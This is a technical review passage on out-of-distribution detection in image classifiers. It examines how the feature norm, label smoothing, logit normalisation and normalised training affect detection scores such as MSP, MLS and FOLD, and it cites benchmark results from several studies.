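The amount of smoothing may also have mattered. The paper gives the best setting as s = 0.9 on TinyImageNet and s = 0 on the other standard datasets, but doesn't define s. If s means the same as in the formula above, the best gap for 20 classes is only about 1.2, which is an unusually tight limit.

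These settings also don't show that smoothing harmed detection on the other datasets. Vaze and colleagues chose them by closed-set accuracy on held-out images of the known classes. A setting of zero means that smoothing didn't improve accuracy, but it could still have improved the AUROC. Rabin and colleagues found this pattern on Tiny ImageNet, though their distance score benefits from any limit on feature length. In their aircraft test, smoothing made detection worse. Aircraft families look much alike, so this may be the second case, in which new classes come close to the same limit as known ones.

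The evidence against label smoothing on ImageNet is indirect, because the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues never varies it alone. The TorchVision 2 recipe includes many other changes, and its calibration error suggests that smoothing wasn't the main one. Accuracy was 80.9%, so overconfidence could account for at most 19.1 of the 41.3 points of calibration error. The rest must come from underconfidence. The common smoothing setting of 0.1 gives a target confidence of about 90%, so smoothing alone is unlikely to explain such severe underconfidence. MixUp and CutMix are more likely causes, since each increased the false acceptance rate when used without the rest of the recipe.

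Distillation is another reason to doubt that soft targets in general harm detection. Like label smoothing, it trains a network toward probabilities below 1, but its targets differ from image to image. A clear photograph of a monarch butterfly may get a target of 0.98 and a blurred one 0.6, so training still encourages larger logits for the clear image, whereas label smoothing gives both images the same target. If this difference matters, distillation should preserve more of the variation in confidence that a detector uses, which would fit the improvement Galil and colleagues found.

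## Experiments that remove the norm from the score or from training

If better training improves detection by making the feature norm more informative, the improvement should shrink when researchers remove the norm. They can remove it from the score by rescaling a trained network's features to a common length before scoring, or from training by computing the loss on features or logits of fixed length.

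### Softmax and logit scores after equal training

Vaze and colleagues scored the same improved networks with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and with the maximum logit score (MLS). The table compares these results with the older MSP results that most papers had quoted. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 each have four known classes from CIFAR-10, with 10 and 50 unknown classes respectively from CIFAR-100.

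| Benchmark | MSP, older training | MSP, better training | MLS, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| House numbers | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

On average, better training added 13.9 points of AUROC, and switching to the MLS added another 1.7. Most of the gain therefore came before the switch, with a score that compresses the norm.

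The MSP still rises with the feature norm, so a growing norm gap can improve it too. The difference between the two scores therefore measures only what the softmax loses, not the norm's full contribution, and this result doesn't show that the contribution was small.

TinyImageNet, where switching from the MSP to the MLS added just 0.3 points, is therefore a poor test. Vaze and colleagues used label smoothing only on this dataset, and it probably kept the loss-minimizing gap between the top logit and the others near 1.2. With 20 classes, an image with that gap has an MSP of 0.15, and one with half the feature norm in the same direction has an MSP of 0.09. The softmax hardly compresses such small logits, so the MSP keeps most of the norm information and the MLS adds little.

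The older results, from 30-epoch networks, also exaggerate the effect of better training. On TinyImageNet, the simplest 100-epoch network already achieved 11.2 of the 25 points that better training added with the MSP. Switching that network from the MSP to the MLS added 0.7 points.

Benchmark results in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also show small AUROC differences between the two scores on the same ResNets. The MLS was higher by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100, 0.4 on ImageNet-200 (a subset with 200 classes) and 2.8 on the full ImageNet. However, its false acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 was worse, at 48.2% against 37.2% for the MSP.

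Even these gains need not come from the norm. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), an early proposal of the MLS, recommends it because the number of classes doesn't affect a logit. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a logit of 10 to each of two similar breeds and zero to 998 other classes. Its MSP is 0.49. With only one of the two breeds in the class list, the same feature would have an MSP of 0.96 and still have a maximum logit of 10. The MLS can therefore do better on long class lists even if all features have the same norm.

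### Scores that use only direction

A score can drop the norm by keeping only the cosine part of each logit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the cosine alone can preserve detection performance. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) splits the maximum logit in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues also found that replacing each class's weight vector with the class's mean feature improved detection. In a fully collapsed network whose features average to zero, these two vectors point the same way, so the improvement suggests that real networks do not fully reach that state.

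Park and colleagues removed the norm by degrees. They replaced each feature h of a finished network with

h / ‖h‖^α

and computed the usual scores from the result. At α = 0 the feature is unchanged, and at α = 1 every feature has length 1. In between, a norm ratio of r becomes r^(1 − α), so a ratio of 2 falls to 1.74 at α = 0.2.

They tested several scores, including their own, FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy curves as the feature changes. With softmax probabilities p_k, it works out as

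Σ_k p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²

This score is the variance of the last layer's weight vectors, weighted by class probability. It is near zero when one class has almost all the probability, and high values mark an image as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets.

| Familiar dataset | Score | Norm kept | Norm partly removed | Norm fully removed |
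|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 89.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReAct | 89.3% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.7% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 87.5% | 87.4% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | ReAct | 88.1% | 88.0% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD | 87.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% |

On CIFAR-10, direction alone detected unfamiliar images better than direction and norm together. On ImageNet-200, removing the norm made every score in the table much worse except the MSP. Park and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of useful information in the norm. But the MSP improved slightly without that information, so the directions must still have separated the images well.

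A more likely cause is the size of the logits. Features of length 1 give small logits, and energy works poorly with small logits when there are many classes. With 200 classes, a top logit of 1 and zeros elsewhere give an energy of 5.307, while 200 zeros give 5.298. Adding 0.01 to every logit would raise the energy by more than this difference, although it favors no class. Such a shift does not change the MSP, which rises from 0.005 to 0.013 when the top logit goes from 0 to 1. FOLD does worse because almost equal probabilities give almost the same variance for every image. Scaling all features to a larger common length, such as 20, would be a fairer test because it would remove differences in norm without shrinking the logits.

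The norm may still help a little on ImageNet-200, where the MSP did 0.7 points better with partial removal than with full removal. But partial removal has an exponent to tune, and part of its lead could come from that tuning.

### Training on normalised features

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) removed the norm from both training and scoring. The researchers trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 15 random seeds per setting. They divided each feature by its norm before the last layer, so the loss depended only on direction. After training, they fitted a normal distribution to each class's training features and scored each test feature, also normalised, by its density under the mixture of these distributions.

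| Network | Features in training | Epochs | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 60 | 91.2% | 82.4% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 350 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Normalised | 60 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 100 | 94.4% | 83.7% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 350 | 95.5% | 87.1% | 93.9% |
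| ResNet-50 | Normalised | 100 | 94.5% | 89.4% | 94.1% |

The normalised ResNet-18 detected both kinds of unfamiliar image better than the ordinary one trained almost six times as long, although it was slightly less accurate. The worst seed's AUROC on house numbers also rose, from 87.7% to 92.4%. After the same number of epochs, the normalised networks were also more accurate than the ordinary ones, so the comparison with the 350-epoch networks is a better guide to the effect of normalisation on detection.

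Normalisation sped up neural collapse. After 60 epochs, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was 0.17 in the ResNet-18 with normalisation and 2.69 without it. Some of this difference is expected, because normalisation gives all features the same length and so removes variation in length within a class. But the angles between class means were also about eight times closer to equal, which normalisation does not impose directly.

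Collapse may not be the reason for the better detection. Over 350 epochs of training, the AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more even, with a correlation of −0.89 between the AUROC and the remaining unevenness. But the two were uncorrelated from epoch 150 onward, and the overall correlation could arise because both change quickly early in training, as accuracy does.

### The norm restored at test time

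Haas, Yolland and Rabus, who also carried out the 2022 study, changed the score in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023). They still normalised the features during training, but at test time they scored familiarity by the feature norm before normalisation. The table gives the AUROC of this norm for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two ResNets without normalisation trained for 350 epochs, regardless of how long the normalised ones trained.

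| Network (epochs with normalisation) | House numbers, without / with | CIFAR-100, without / with | Accuracy, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (60) | 77.8% / 97.4% | 81.0% / 88.7% | 93.7% / 92.6% |
| ResNet-18 (350) | 77.8% / 96.0% | 81.0% / 89.7% | 93.7% / 93.4% |
| ResNet-50 (100) | 85.8% / 98.6% | 77.7% / 90.4% | 93.8% / 94.1% |
| ResNet-50 (350) | 85.8% / 96.1% | 77.7% / 88.9% | 93.8% / 94.6% |
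| Compact transformer (300) | 62.2% / 92.0% | 70.9% / 89.7% | 96.4% / 96.4% |

The norm became much more informative when the loss no longer depended on it. The effect was largest on German traffic signs, where the norm of an ordinary ResNet-18 was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.5% against house numbers and 45.7% against CIFAR-100. Normalised training raised these figures to 95.6% and 93.6%, although accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.8%.

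TinyImageNet was an exception. For a ResNet-18 trained on it, normalisation raised the AUROC of the norm against house numbers from 65.7% to 85.4%, but against CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell from 63.5% to 62.0%. Accuracy also fell, from 46.5% to 39.9%. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

The experiment also confirms that the MSP can carry most of the norm's information. Haas and colleagues computed the MSP from the unnormalised features after shrinking them all by the same factor, which they tuned on test data. For the 60-epoch ResNet-18, the MSP's AUROC against house numbers was 96.8%, close to the norm's 97.4%, and the MSP rose almost linearly with the norm. A strong MSP result, such as the one Vaze and colleagues obtained, can therefore depend heavily on the norm.

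### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removed the norm one layer later. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the vector of all logits by τ times its length before the softmax in the loss. With τ = 0.04, which they used for CIFAR-10, the resulting vector always has length 25 during training, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. At test time they computed the scores from the unnormalised logits.

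They trained a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, using five seeds. They also tried the more obvious remedy of adding a penalty on the norm of the logit vector to the cross-entropy loss. The table gives mean logit norms for CIFAR-10 and for house numbers, and the MSP's performance averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Loss | Logit norm, familiar | Logit norm, house numbers | Ratio | AUROC of MSP | False acceptance rate |
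|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| With length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 96.9% | 15.7% |

LogitNorm cut the difference between the mean norms for familiar and unfamiliar inputs from 1.89 to 0.99 but raised their ratio from 1.2 to 3.0. The penalty also shortened the logit vectors, but by almost the same amount for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so small logits alone can't explain LogitNorm's success.

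ODIN's temperature of 1,000 undoes the compression that large logits cause, but its AUROC was still only 87.2% on the cross-entropy network, against 97.4% on the LogitNorm network. LogitNorm must therefore have changed how the network arranges the images, not just the scale of its outputs.

Accuracy hardly changed. In a ResNet-34, it went from 95.0% to 95.1%, while the AUROC of the MSP rose from 91.2% to 97.0%. The wide network's calibration error rose from 3.2 to 67.0 points because small logits give low confidence even to correct labels. Rescaling the logits by a single factor reduced the error to 0.4 points. Detection improved while calibration worsened, which is further evidence that good calibration does not explain good detection.

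*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) extends the method and reports that the modified version improved six detection scores, on unfamiliar data both similar to the training set and very different from it. One of the six was the distance-based KNN, so the benefit isn't limited to scores computed from logits.

### How an unrewarded norm can become informative

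Haas and colleagues explain the informative norm by the direction of the gradient. If the loss depends on the feature h only through u = h/‖h‖, then

∂L/∂h = (1/‖h‖) × (∂L/∂u − (u · ∂L/∂u) u)

The subtraction removes the part along h, so the gradient is at right angles to the feature. A step of length d in that direction changes the norm by Pythagoras' theorem, and after many steps

final norm² = starting norm² + sum of all d²

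A feature that starts at length 3 and takes 100 steps of length 1, each perpendicular to its current direction, ends at length 10.4. With steps of length 0.2, it ends at 3.6. The norm therefore depends on how much training has moved the feature. Haas and colleagues suggest that visual patterns common to many training images produce the most consistent weight changes, and that images containing these patterns therefore end up with the longest features.

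They argue that neural collapse under ordinary cross-entropy makes the norms too similar to be informative. Equal norms among familiar images would help detection if unfamiliar images had shorter features, so the argument holds only if the network gives unfamiliar images about the same norm. Haas and colleagues found this in their ordinary ResNet-18, where CIFAR-10, house numbers, scrambled images and random noise had almost the same mean norm. With normalised training, CIFAR-10 images had much longer features than the rest.

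Cross-entropy doesn't always even out the norms in this way, since the norm alone detected new classes very well in Vaze and colleagues' small network. That network differed in design, number of classes and training, and it's unclear which difference matters.

To test their explanation, Haas and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by final norm and measured how far their features moved between epochs. The longest features moved most, as predicted. But when two vectors turn through the same angle, the longer one moves further. A turn of 5 degrees moves a feature of length 40 by 3.5, and a feature of length 10 by only 0.9. Measuring the angles as well would show whether training turned the longest features more.

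The formula also assumes that each feature can change independently, but training changes only the weights, which all images share. In a homogeneous network, if the loss doesn't depend on feature length, its gradient is perpendicular to the full weight vector. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weights slightly, which tends to lengthen the features of all images by the same factor. This doesn't change the ratio between familiar and unfamiliar norms, so the difference between them must come from weight changes that affect familiar patterns more than others.

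Weight decay probably increases the norm gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Under LogitNorm, the loss doesn't reward longer logit vectors for any image, so decay can shrink them until growth from the sideways steps balances it. This would explain why the logit norm for familiar images ended at only 1.48 instead of growing. Unfamiliar images gain less from the sideways steps, so their norm could settle lower. When a length penalty is added to cross-entropy instead, the cross-entropy still rewards longer logit vectors while the penalty opposes them. The two can balance at a short length for familiar images without making the vectors for unfamiliar images relatively shorter.

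### The norm as a link between accuracy and detection

In the experiments with normalised training, higher accuracy did not go with a more informative norm, which is evidence against the norm being the main link between accuracy and detection. When Haas and colleagues extended the ResNet-50's training from 100 to 350 epochs, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, but the norm's AUROC fell by 2.5 points on house numbers and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs, normalisation made the norm far more informative while accuracy fell. These networks were trained with an unusual loss, though, so the norm could still account for some of the correlation between accuracy and detection in ordinary networks.

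Good detection doesn't require the norm either. The 2022 normalised networks and the fully normalised MSP on CIFAR-10 both used only the features' direction, and both did at least as well as most of the ordinary networks and scores they were compared with. This fits the finding that unfamiliar features become nearly orthogonal to the class means late in training, which separates them from familiar features regardless of their length.

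No experiment has measured how much of the benefit of better training comes through the norm. Park and colleagues removed the norm from finished networks without varying how well they were trained, and Vaze and colleagues varied the training but used scores that keep at least part of the norm. Applying a direction-only score at every step of the TinyImageNet series would combine the two approaches. If its AUROC rose as much as that of the MLS, better directions would be enough to explain the gain. If it rose less, the difference would be an estimate of the norm's share.
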